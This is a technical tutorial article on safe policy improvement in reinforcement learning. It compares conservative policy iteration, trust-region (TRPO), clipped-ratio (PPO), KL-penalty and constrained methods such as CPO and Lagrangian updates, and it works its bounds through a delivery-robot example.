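# Conservative policy improvement compared with trust-region and KL-constrained methods in safe reinforcement learning

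## What can go wrong when a policy is updated from estimated values?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act in ways that collect more reward in the long run. With many methods, the agent repeatedly gathers data using its current behaviour, estimates how good each action is, and shifts towards the actions that look best. This shift is risky because some estimates are wrong and the agent will act on them. Trust-region and KL-constrained methods limit how far the behaviour may move in one round. Error-aware methods set the limits according to how precisely the data determine each action's value.

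### States, actions and values

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a next state, whose probability depends only on s and a. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) mention a second reading of γ in their textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning*: if an episode ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, its undiscounted rewards add up to the same return on average. Such an episode lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, 1/(1 − γ) is also the largest possible discounted return.

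The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return from s onwards under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than the policy's average behaviour in s.

In a simple example, a delivery robot starts every run at a fork between a corridor and a yard. The corridor gives a certain reward of 0.6 and ends the run. The yard gives no immediate reward and leads to a second choice, between a path that gives a certain 0.8 and a ramp that gives 1 in one run out of five and otherwise 0. The old policy, β, takes the corridor in 90% of runs, and in the yard it takes the path 90% of the time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the yard is worth 0.74 on arrival, so choosing it at the fork is worth 0.666, and the old policy as a whole is worth 0.607.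 The yard therefore has an advantage of +0.059 at the fork. Inside the yard, the path has an advantage of +0.06 and the ramp has an advantage of −0.54.

Policy iteration, the classic method, alternates two steps. Policy evaluation computes the values of the current policy, and policy improvement creates a "greedy" policy that takes the action with the highest value in every state. If the values are exact, the new policy is never worse than the old one. Changing only the first action raises the return from that state or leaves it the same, and the same argument applies at every later state. With exact values, the robot would always take the yard and then the path, for a return of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

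Suppose the robot must learn the values from 100 runs, of which 90 go through the corridor, nine go along the path, and one goes up the ramp and happens to succeed. The estimated value of the ramp is then 1, so the greedy policy takes the yard and the ramp every time. Its true return is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is 70% below the old policy's. If the ramp run had failed, as it does four times out of five, the same rule would have found the best policy. Averaged over both cases, the greedy update has a return of 0.612, slightly higher than the old policy's, so the average return is a very poor measure of the risk.

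A performance collapse is a large fall in the return that the agent actually obtains. The *Proximal Policy Optimization* page of OpenAI's Spinning Up teaching guide uses the term for the result of stepping too far in one update. The fall can also come gradually. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) describe networks that lose the ability to keep learning as their training data change, until their performance eventually collapses.

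Function approximation is another source of error, besides small samples. In large problems the agent cannot store a separate value for every state, so it fits a function, often a neural network, that generalises from some states to others. Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Critics*, note that such functions tend to overestimate some action values and underestimate others, and that policy iteration loses its guarantee of steady improvement even when the function is linear. A greedy update picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to favour overestimated actions. The possible loss grows with the horizon. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, cite the standard worst case: if no estimated state value is off by more than ε, the greedy policy can fall short of the old one by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the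 discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 100, and an error of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 19.8.

### The performance difference lemma

That worst case is crude, since it looks only at the largest error anywhere. A sharper account starts from an exact identity, the performance difference lemma. In words, the new policy's return exceeds the old policy's by the sum of the old policy's advantages along the road that the new policy travels. In symbols, write J for the return from the starting state, π for the new policy, and d_π(s, a) for the discounted share of its steps in which π is in state s and takes action a. Then

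J(π) − J(β) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d_π(s, a) · A_β(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The factor 1/(1 − γ) turns an average per step into a total.

To prove the lemma, we follow the new policy and add and subtract the old policy's value at every state it reaches. These values all cancel in the sum except the first, which is J(β). Each step then contributes the reward plus γ times the old value of the next state, minus the old value of the current state, which on average is the advantage. For the greedy robot that chooses the ramp, the advantages sum to 0.059 − 0.9 × 0.54 = −0.427, matching the fall from 0.607 to 0.18. Kakade and Langford usually get credit for the lemma, though Agarwal and colleagues add that it was implicit in earlier analyses, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also cites Howard's 1960 work.

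*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) shows that an update cannot lower the return if the new policy's expected advantage is zero or more in every state. A greedy step on exact values always meets this condition. With estimated values, the expected advantage will typically be negative in some states. Whether these states matter depends on how often the new policy visits them, and the agent has no data from the new policy yet. For example, a bad estimate for a ramp does little harm if a robot's old policy goes up the ramp in one run out of a hundred, but may do much more if the new policy does so every time.

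### A bound with two penalties

Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. A safe update requires accurate values in the states the updated policy will visit, but the updated policy depends on those values. The paper's bound splits the difficulty into two terms.

Let q(s, a) be the estimate of the old policy's action value. The value error is the gap between Q_β(s, a) and q(s, a). Replacing the true action value in the lemma with its estimate splits the improvement into two parts. One is the estimated gain G, which is the average of q(s, a) − V_β(s) over the new policy's visits. The other is the average value error over the same visits, which can do no more damage than its absolute size, E_π. Hence

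J(π) − J(β) ≥ (G − E_π) / (1 − γ).

For the misled robot, the estimated gain of 0.365 minus the error term of 0.792 exactly equals the true change, a loss of 0.427, because both errors on its route are overestimates.

Nobody can measure E_π before the new policy has run. What training can reduce is E_μ, the average absolute error on the training data μ. Sandhu and Parr therefore bound the first by the second plus a term for the shift in visits. Let D be the total variation distance between the visits of the new policy and the training data, that is, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If no value error exceeds 1/(1 − γ), then

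J(π) − J(β) ≥ G/(1 − γ) − E_μ/(1 − γ) − 2D/(1 − γ)².

The first penalty is for errors that the training data could have revealed. It has one factor of 1/(1 − γ), from the lemma, because errors at each step add up over an episode. The second penalty is for shifting visits to where data are scarce. It has the same factor from the lemma and another because the bound treats errors there as being as large as the largest possible return. With γ = 0.99, the coefficient of D is 20,000, so a 1% shift in visits adds a penalty of 200, twice the largest possible return. A third factor appears when the limit applies to the policy itself, because small deviations accumulate from step to step. Sandhu and Parr use a lemma from the textbook by Agarwal and colleagues, which shows that keeping the policy change in every state below δ(1 − γ) is enough to keep the shift in visits below δ.

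The robot example shows how loose the bound can be. The robot's error on the training data contributes only 0.014, compared with 0.792 on the new policy's visits. The shift D is 0.18, and its penalty is 35.8, although no return in this problem exceeds 1. The bound is therefore more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a forecast. It also depends on quantities the agent does not know, since G averages over the new policy's visits and uses the old policy's true state values. Finally, the bound assumes a cap on the value error, and Sandhu and Parr admit that deep networks may not satisfy this assumption.

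### Limit the shift, or allow for the error

A trust-region update reduces the second penalty by keeping the new policy close to the old one, so that D stays small and the old data remain relevant. Its measure of distance ignores how well each action's value is known. If the robot moves only a tenth of the way from the old policy to the mistaken greedy one, its return drops slightly, from 0.607 to 0.603, instead of collapsing. But small steps also limit improvement when the values are right. A tenth of the step towards the best policy gains 0.007, while the full step gains 0.113. *Simple Policy Optimization* describes the same trade-off in deep reinforcement learning, where a large step may collapse the policy's performance and a small one makes poor use of the data.

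An error-aware update is based on E_π, the error on the new policy's visits, and tries to keep probability away from actions whose errors are likely to be large. The two penalties derived from E_π don't distinguish these actions from the others, because they multiply the whole shift by the worst possible error. They therefore treat the robot's estimates for the corridor as no more accurate than its estimates for the ramp.

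Two small policy changes can look equally safe but have opposite effects on the true return. One moves 20 percentage points of probability from the corridor to the yard, without changing the behaviour in the yard, and raises the return by 0.013. The other moves 20 points from the path to the ramp and lowers the return by 0.011. Both appear to raise the return according to the estimates, and a limit on how far the policy can move in each state treats them alike. The estimate for the yard rests on ten runs and the one for the ramp on a single run, so a method that accounts for estimation error could help distinguish them. But a single run shows no spread, so the method needs a prior assumption about how noisy the returns are, and a bad assumption would bring the problem back.

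Other methods avoid this choice. Eshwar and colleagues keep the greedy step but change the evaluation so that the estimates stay below the true values. Sandhu and Parr shift the training data towards the next policy before adopting it.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

"Close" can mean several things. For a single state, with π(a) and β(a) for the new and old probabilities of an action, four measures matter most:

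- total variation distance: ½ Σ |π(a) − β(a)|
- KL(new‖old): Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a))
- KL(old‖new): Σ β(a) · ln(β(a)/π(a))
- chi-squared divergence: Σ (π(a) − β(a))² / β(a)

The middle two are the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the logarithm of a probability ratio. Authors disagree on which direction to call "forward", so the order of the two names is the thing to check. Here are the four measures for a choice between two actions, such as corridor and yard:

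| Old policy | New policy | Total variation | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 1.78 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.40 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 16.2 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.11 | infinite | 0.11 |
| 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.10 | infinite | 0.11 | infinite |

The first two rows move the same amount of probability, so their total variation is the same. But the rare action becomes 41 times as likely in the second row, against five times in the first, and the chi-squared divergence is nine times as large. KL(new‖old) also rises, though far less, and KL(old‖new) barely changes. The last two rows show that any finite limit on KL(old‖new) prevents the new policy from dropping an action that the old one used, while a finite limit on KL(new‖old) or chi-squared prevents it from taking up an action that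 the old one never tried.

Schulman and colleagues use the fact that the square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so a KL limit of 0.01 also keeps total variation to at most 0.1. None of the four formulas includes the error in the value estimates. Chi-squared and KL(new‖old) are sensitive to how rare an action was under the old policy, and rare actions usually have little data. However, a rare action's value can still be well known, and the estimate for a common action can be badly biased.

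### Two meanings of "safe"

Sandhu and Parr call an update safe if the new policy is no worse than the old one. Nobody can guarantee that with limited data, so the usual aim is safe policy improvement, which means finding a policy that, with high probability, is at most a stated margin worse than the old one. If the permitted failure rate is 5%, the greedy robot fails this test for any sensible margin, because 20% of ramp runs mislead it.

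Elsewhere in safe reinforcement learning, "safe" refers to avoiding harm that the reward leaves out. Suppose the way into the yard crosses a forklift lane, and the owner allows a crossing in at most 20% of runs. The old policy crosses in 10%. The best policy for the reward raises the return to 0.72 but crosses every time, so it is unsafe in this second sense even though it is safe in the first. A robot that always takes the corridor never crosses the lane, but it earns 0.600, a little less than the old policy. A constrained Markov decision process includes such a limit as a constraint on a separate cost. The bound above does not include this cost, so an update that brought both of the bound's penalties to zero could still send the robot across the lane on every run.

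## How do trust-region and KL-constrained methods limit an update?

The simplest way to limit an update is to follow the greedy policy only some of the time. In conservative policy iteration, the method that Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002, the agent draws each action from the greedy policy with probability α and from the old policy otherwise. With π⁺ for the greedy policy, the new policy is

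π(a|s) = (1 − α) · β(a|s) + α · π⁺(a|s).

Later methods limit a distance or a probability ratio instead of a mixing weight, but their guarantees were developed from the one for this mixture.

### A small dose of the greedy policy

The delivery robot example shows why a small weight α helps. The robot's misled greedy policy takes the yard and then the ramp, with true advantages of +0.059 and −0.54. The old policy enters the yard in only 10% of runs, so over the old policy's visits these advantages add up to 0.059 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.54 = +0.011. As α grows, the robot reaches the yard more often and the ramp does more harm. The return changes by 0.0108α − 0.437α², so it improves slightly for any α below about 2.5%, even though adopting the greedy policy fully would lower it by about 0.43.

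Kakade and Langford's theorem covers the general case. Let Ā be the greedy policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits. Let ε be the largest absolute value, in any single state, of the greedy policy's expected advantage. (From here on, ε measures an advantage, not an error in the values.) Then

J(π) − J(β) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [Ā − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))].

The first term is the gain if the agent kept visiting the same states as before. The second is a penalty for the change in visits. For small α, it grows with α² because the harm requires two actions drawn from the greedy policy, each with probability α. With probability (1 − α)^t, the agent has drawn no greedy action before step t, and it is in the states where the old policy would have been. A greedy action can do worse than expected only after an earlier one has led the agent to different states.

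The bound depends on ε, which Kakade and Langford replace with the largest value that the rewards allow. They scale all values by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and the largest reward R. Maximising the bound then gives a weight of (1 − γ)Ā/(4R) and a guaranteed gain of Ā²/(8R).

Their full algorithm also allows for estimation error, but only in the average Ā. For a chosen tolerance ε, it takes enough samples to estimate Ā to within ε/3, and it stops if the estimate is below 2ε/3. Otherwise, it subtracts ε/3 from the estimate and uses the result to calculate the weight. With high probability, every update then improves the return, and the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² updates, or 7,200 if ε is a tenth of R.

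Accuracy on average is a much weaker requirement than a small error in every state, but it still has to hold. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) notes that conservative policy iteration may fail to improve the policy if the evaluation error is very large, and that enough simulated runs from the visited states can control this error. Kakade and Langford also assume that the agent can restart from a spread of states that the designer chooses, and they guarantee improvement only in the average return from those states. They acknowledge that the return from the real starting state need not rise at every update.

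### Choosing the weight from a tighter bound

In *Safe Policy Iteration*, Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013) also choose each new policy by maximising a lower bound on the improvement, but with a bound that takes account of how much the two policies differ. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) tightened it further in a journal article of the same title. Their weight is

α = (1 − γ)Ā / (γ · D₁ · S), or 1 if this is larger than 1.

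Here D₁ is twice the total variation distance between the greedy and the old policy, averaged over the old policy's visits. S is the gap between the greedy policy's highest and lowest expected advantage in any state. If the greedy policy matches the old one in most states, D₁ is small and the rule permits a large step. Conservative policy iteration does not take this similarity into account when setting its step size.

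For the robot, suppose that all values are exact and the greedy policy takes the yard and the path. The two methods then allow these steps:

| Rule for the weight | Weight α | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration, ε replaced by its largest possible value | 0.0016% | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |
| Conservative policy iteration, ε known | 0.31% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
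| Safe Policy Iteration, S known | 6.6% | 0.0021 | 0.0045 |

The full greedy step, which is safe with exact values, would gain 0.113. All three rules miss most of that gain because they use only an average and an extreme of the advantages and don't account for the greedy policy being better in every state. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on the distance from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N updates, whereas the bound for ordinary policy iteration with exact values shrinks exponentially.

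Much of the improvement over conservative policy iteration also depends on knowing S. Because S is an extreme, estimating it takes many samples, so for sampled data Metelli and colleagues use its largest possible value instead, which lowers the robot's weight to 0.0022%. Like Kakade and Langford, they also subtract the possible estimation error from Ā before setting the weight.

If the robot's one ramp run happens to succeed, the misled greedy policy's advantages appear to sum to 0.140 over the old policy's visits, but the true sum is 0.011. Safe Policy Iteration's formula, which assumes exact values, then gives the greedy policy a weight of 4.4% and a supposedly guaranteed gain of 0.003, but the return falls by 0.0004. Subtracting an error allowance of 0.13 from the apparent sum would cut the weight to 0.3% and raise the return by 0.00003. The small step therefore limits the loss even when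 the guarantee fails, but restoring the guarantee requires the subtraction. The allowance is a single number for the whole policy, so subtracting it doesn't change the greedy policy's mix of yard and ramp.

Neither method transfers easily to deep reinforcement learning. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), both methods' guarantees hold only when the agent can store a separate value for each state, or nearly so.

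### From a mixing weight to a KL limit

Mixtures are also awkward in practice because the policy after k updates is a blend of k + 1 policies. Lazić, Hao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* that with neural networks, the agent would have to store and evaluate many of them. Schulman and colleagues' Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) uses a single network and extends the guarantee from mixtures to any new policy.

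TRPO starts from a surrogate objective, a stand-in for the return that the agent can estimate from old data:

L(π) = J(β) + 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d_β(s) · π(a|s) · A_β(s, a).

This is the performance difference lemma, except that the share of visits d_β(s) comes from the old policy instead of the new one. The surrogate and the true return agree for very small policy changes but can differ widely for large ones. The robot's yard-and-ramp policy has a true return of 0.18, but even with exact advantages its surrogate value is 0.617, slightly above the old policy's 0.607.

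Schulman and colleagues bound the gap. Let α now stand for the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ε for the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Then

J(π) ≥ L(π) − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² · α².

The proof uses the same random draws for both policies, so that at each step they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. The surrogate correctly counts the effect of the first step at which they disagree. Its error comes only from the second disagreement onwards, so the error bound is again proportional to α². Because α² is at most the largest KL(old‖new) in any state, the same bound holds with that divergence in place of α².

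If the advantages are exact, an algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update can never lower the return. When the new policy equals the old one, the penalty is zero and the right-hand side is exactly J(β), so the maximum is at least J(β). The true return of the new policy is at least as high as that maximum.

It also permits only tiny updates. With γ = 0.99, the coefficient is 4 × 0.99/0.01² = 39,600, multiplied by ε. If the largest advantage is 1, the penalty for a KL divergence of 0.01 is 396, even if no return exceeds 100. The surrogate gain cannot exceed 2εα/(1 − γ), because moving a fraction α of the probability from the worst action to the best gains at most 2ε per time step. This gain can outweigh the penalty only if α is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), or 0.5%, whatever the value of ε, so the theorem cannot certify a larger update. For example, a policy that chooses evenly between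 two actions could shift no further than 50.5% and 49.5%.

Schulman and colleagues therefore make three departures from the theorem:

- They replace the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the divergence and maximise the surrogate within it, because they found it hard to choose a smaller penalty coefficient that worked reliably.
- They limit the average of KL(old‖new) over the states visited, since a separate limit for every state is impractical.
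- They use sampled estimates of the action values, and say plainly that their theory ignores the estimation error. They add that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would carry over.

The update finds a direction using a linear approximation of the surrogate and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, then searches along that direction for an acceptable step. In all the experiments, δ was 0.01. A divergence of this size allows an average total variation distance of up to 0.07, which is fourteen times the largest change that the theorem can certify in any state.

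The evidence for these departures is experimental. In five runs per method on simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots, TRPO learned all three gaits. A natural policy gradient, which uses much the same direction but a fixed penalty coefficient, never got the hopper or the walker to move forward, even with the best of the step sizes Schulman and colleagues tried. Balancing a pole on a cart was a small enough task that they could also test a limit on the largest divergence in any state. That version learned somewhat more slowly than the one with the average limit, but the results were similar overall. These tests support a KL limit as a practical way to set the step size, but they don't restore the guarantee.

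### How bad can one trust-region step be?

A weaker guarantee does survive. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, derived it for an algorithm that also keeps separate costs within limits, but it applies to trust-region updates in general. They first prove a version of the bound whose penalty depends on the average total variation distance over the old policy's visits, and so fits the average limit that the algorithm really uses. They then observe that the old policy always satisfies the limit and has a surrogate gain of zero. The update picks the policy with the highest surrogate inside the limit, so its surrogate gain cannot be negative. Only the penalty remains:

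J(π) − J(β) ≥ −√(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is −1,400ε. If the maximum return is 100, the bound rules out a drop from 100 to zero only when ε is below about 0.07. With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is −12.7ε and the maximum return is 10.

The worst-case loss is proportional to the square root of the limit, so making the limit one hundred times smaller makes the worst case only ten times better. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1 from one update would require a δ of about 0.000000005. At the limits people use in practice, the result therefore shows how the possible loss depends on the step size and the horizon, but it is very little help in predicting the loss.

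Achiam and colleagues write the limit with KL(new‖old), while TRPO uses KL(old‖new). The bound holds for both because either divergence puts the same limit on the total variation distance. It requires exact advantages, because with inexact ones a surrogate gain that looks positive may be negative. If no action value is off by more than e, these errors can add a loss of up to √(2δ) · e/(1 − γ), or 14e in the example. The KL limit therefore also reduces the effect of value errors, but it does so uniformly.

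The bound is loose partly because TRPO limits the change in action probabilities, whereas the surrogate fails when the new policy visits different states, as Touati, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization*. Converting a limit on action probabilities into one on state visits adds a further factor of 1/(1 − γ). Penalizing the shift in visits directly avoids this factor and, with exact values, would guarantee that no update lowers the return. Because the new policy has not yet run, Touati and colleagues estimate the shift from old data, using a second network trained adversarially against the policy. The resulting limit is tighter than TRPO's computable one but introduces estimation error.

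### Clipping the probability ratio

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) drops the explicit KL limit and changes the objective instead. For each sampled action, let r be the probability ratio, Â the estimated advantage and c a small constant such as 0.2. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) maximises the average over the samples of

min( r · Â, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) · Â ),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c with the nearer end of the range.

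Suppose an action has an estimated advantage of +2. Raising its probability increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, and the objective then stays at 2.4. For an action with an advantage of −2, lowering the probability increases the objective until the ratio falls to 0.8. If the second action's ratio has instead risen to 1.5, the minimum selects the unclipped value of −3 rather than the clipped −2.4, so lowering the ratio still increases the objective.

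Clipping removes the incentive to move a sample's probability ratio outside the clipping range, as *Simple Policy Optimization* also describes, but it doesn't prevent the ratio from moving outside. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each update, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, however large it is. After that, a clipped sample contributes no gradient, but other samples change the same network and can push its ratio further out.

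The clipped objective, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* calls a pessimistic bound, is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, not on the return. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that many PPO implementations contain no KL term and that their objective is then not generally a lower bound on the return, so the argument for guaranteed improvement no longer applies. Touati and colleagues show that the clipped objective does give a lower bound on the return after subtracting a penalty for the change in how often the policy visits each state, though this bound assumes exact advantages.

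Suppose the misled robot's update stops at the edge of a clip range of 0.2. The probabilities of the yard and the ramp both rise from 10% to 12%, and the return hardly changes. New data would probably correct the mistake in the next round, but a badly fitted value function can cause the same mistake in many rounds. The limit on each update doesn't limit the total change, because each round starts from the policy that the last one produced. After twelve rounds with the same mistake, both probabilities would be 89% and the return would have fallen to 0.28.

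### Penalising KL(new‖old)

A KL penalty lets the size of the step depend on the size of the advantages. In each state, the update maximises

Σ π(a) · Â(a) − T · KL(new‖old),

where the temperature T sets the price of moving away from the old policy. This problem has an exact solution. Adding a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities' sum at 1 and setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

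Â(a) − T · [ln(π(a)/β(a)) + 1] − λ = 0.

The logarithm of the probability ratio is therefore Â(a)/T plus a constant that is the same for every action, and so

π(a) ∝ β(a) · exp(Â(a)/T).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its sum over all actions. In the yard, the misled robot believes that the ramp is worth 0.2 more than the path. The update raises the probability of the ramp from 10% to 12% at T = 1, and from 10% to 45% at T = 0.1. The size of the step has no fixed limit, so a large overestimate can cause a large step. The robot estimates the ramp's value as 1 when it is actually 0.2, and this error of 0.8 multiplies the odds of taking the ramp by 2.2 at T = 1 and by about 3,000 at T = 0.1.

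If a hard KL limit is what stops the update, multiplying all the advantages by ten changes nothing, because the best policy within the limit stays the same. With a KL penalty, the same change multiplies the logarithms of the relative probability ratios by ten. Lazić and colleagues show how this difference matters when estimates are noisy, using a two-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and two actions. One arm has a higher average reward, and the agent estimates the difference afresh from each batch of pulls.

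With the hard limit, only the sign of the estimated difference between the arms matters, so whenever noise makes the worse arm look better, the policy moves towards it until it hits the limit. In one setting studied by Lazić and colleagues, with 20 pulls per batch, noise of variance 1 and a true difference of 0.5, this happens at least 13% of the time. They prove that under a fixed limit the average shortfall per pull does not shrink to zero. With the penalty, repeated updates give a policy proportional to the exponential of the sum of all past advantage estimates, so independent errors tend to cancel. In example runs of 100 batches, the penalised update settled on the better arm every time, while TRPO kept switching between arms.

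The limits in those runs were between 0.1 and 1, at least ten times TRPO's usual 0.01. After a misleading batch, a limit of 0.1 lets the probability of the better arm fall from 100% to 90%, while a limit of 0.01 lets it fall only to 99%. So the oscillation would be much milder at the usual setting, although it would never stop.

The penalty's guarantee that the average shortfall per step tends to zero requires the exact exponential solution and an estimation error that shrinks in proportion to the square root of the batch size. With neural networks, computing the exact solution would mean keeping every past value network and evaluating all of them at each step, so practical versions approximate it by adjusting a single policy network by gradient descent on the penalised objective. The averaging reduces noise but not bias. If the value network overestimates an action by the same amount b in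 every round, each update multiplies the odds of that action by an extra exp(b/T), so the errors add up.

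## How do constrained methods enforce a separate safety limit?

Constrained methods limit how often a delivery robot crosses the forklift lane, whereas a trust region only limits how much the robot's policy changes in each update. With a trust region alone, the robot can still learn over many small updates to cross the lane on every run.

### A reward to maximise and a cost to limit

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to the ordinary kind, with a limit d for each. The cost of a policy, J_C(π), is the expected discounted sum of its costs. The task is to

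maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

For the robot, entering the yard has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the limit is 0.2. The robot crosses the lane on its first step or not at all, so J_C is the share of runs with a crossing. If the robot always takes the path once it is in the yard, a crossing rate of y gives a return of 0.6 + 0.12y. The best policy within the limit therefore crosses in 20% of runs and has a return of 0.624, compared with 0.607 for the old policy and 0.72 for a robot without a limit. This policy has to choose at random whether to cross, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that picks one fixed action in each state.

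The limit applies to an average, so some episodes may still do harm. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) consider an average limit reasonable for wear or battery use but not for collisions with people. They give 25 as a typical limit in Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. If each unsafe step counts as 1, this limit allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

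### Constrained Policy Optimization step by step

Costs have values and advantages too. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) measures how much more cost an action leads to than the old policy's average behaviour in the same state. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues built on their trust-region bound, uses cost advantages to predict the new policy's cost from old data:

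J_C(β) + 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d_β(s) · π(a|s) · A_C(s, a).

This is the surrogate objective with costs in place of rewards. CPO looks for the policy with the highest reward surrogate among those whose predicted cost is at most d and whose average KL(new‖old) is at most δ. For a neural network, it solves an approximate version of this problem:

1. Run the old policy. From these runs, estimate its cost, the gradient g of the reward surrogate, the gradient b of the predicted cost, and a matrix H that describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the network's parameters change.
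2. Treat the reward and the cost as linear and the divergence as quadratic. Find the parameter change x that maximises g·x, subject to J_C(β) − d + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ · xᵀHx ≤ δ.
3. Shorten the step if necessary, until the sampled estimates of the cost and the divergence are within their limits.
4. If no change satisfies both constraints, take a recovery step instead, which reduces the cost as far as the KL limit allows and ignores the reward.

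Suppose the robot knows all values exactly and the KL limit at the fork is 0.01. Starting from a crossing rate of 10%, the first update raises the rate to 14.5% and the second to 19.7%. The KL limit would allow the third update to reach 25.5%, but the cost limit stops it at 20%. A robot that starts at 30% cannot reach 20% in one update. Its recovery step lowers the rate to 23.7%, and the next ordinary update lowers it to 20%.

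The prediction is exact here because the cost depends on a single choice. In longer tasks, the new policy visits different states and its true cost can exceed the prediction. Achiam and colleagues bound the excess in the same way as the fall in return:

J_C(π) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. Their experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which allows an excess of up to 5,629 · ε_C. With a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 200, and the limits in the experiments were between 0.1 and 10. The bound also assumes exact cost advantages. *ProSh* (2025) notes that methods of this kind give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

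In most of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues therefore add a safety margin to the true cost, equal to a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. They trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in a circle that extended beyond a permitted zone. They also trained the point mass and the four-legged robot to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost, including any margin, close to the limit throughout training, and almost exactly on it for the point mass. In a separate comparison of true costs, CPO without the margin was close to the limit but above it, and adding the margin removed nearly all of the excess.

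### Putting a price on cost

A Lagrangian or primal-dual method turns the limit into a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier. The policy update tries to maximise J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), and the price then changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a learning rate. The price rises after a violation and falls when the cost is below the limit.

In the robot's problem, the right penalty for crossing is 0.12, the amount by which the yard and path beat the corridor. The best response is to cross every time if the penalty is lower than this, and never to cross if it is higher. Suppose the robot adopts the best response in every round, with η = 0.25 and a current penalty of 0.10. It crosses on every run, and the penalty jumps to 0.30. It then stops crossing for four rounds while the penalty falls back to 0.10, and the cycle repeats. The average crossing rate over the five rounds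 is 20%, but the robot never has a policy that crosses in 20% of runs.

Practical methods change the policy gradually, which makes the swings in cost smaller, but the mechanism is the same. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) suggests two reasons for the oscillation. First, the penalty on cost falls once the policy is safe, so updates favor reward again. Second, the agent learns its reward estimates mainly from data outside the safe region or near its edge, so they may be unreliable inside it.

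Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust-region step. The Lagrangian method usually finished training within the limit but exceeded it along the way. On the circle task, the four-legged robot learned to run at around iteration 350, and its cost rose sharply before the method could increase the penalty weight enough. For the point mass, an initial penalty weight of 1,000 prevented violations but could substantially reduce return. Fixed weights were also hard to choose. On the circle task, a weight of 1 led to massive violations, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. CPO avoids this choice by calculating a new weight from scratch at every update.

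### Projection and newer trust regions

Another approach is to improve the policy first and correct the cost afterwards. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes an early version, PCPO, which ignores the cost in its first step and then projects the policy back into an approximate safe set. *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two steps. If a robot's crossing rate started at 19.7%, the first step would raise it to 25.5% and the second would bring it back to 20%. With only one parameter to adjust, the result is the same as CPO's, but with thousands of parameters the two approaches can produce different policies.

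Yang and colleagues object that CPO relies on linear and quadratic approximations without a theory of how large their errors are, and that its calculations with the matrix H take a lot of compute. CUP instead optimises the original surrogates with ordinary gradient descent. Its bounds also cover generalised advantage estimates, which combine prediction errors over several steps to reduce noise but introduce some bias.

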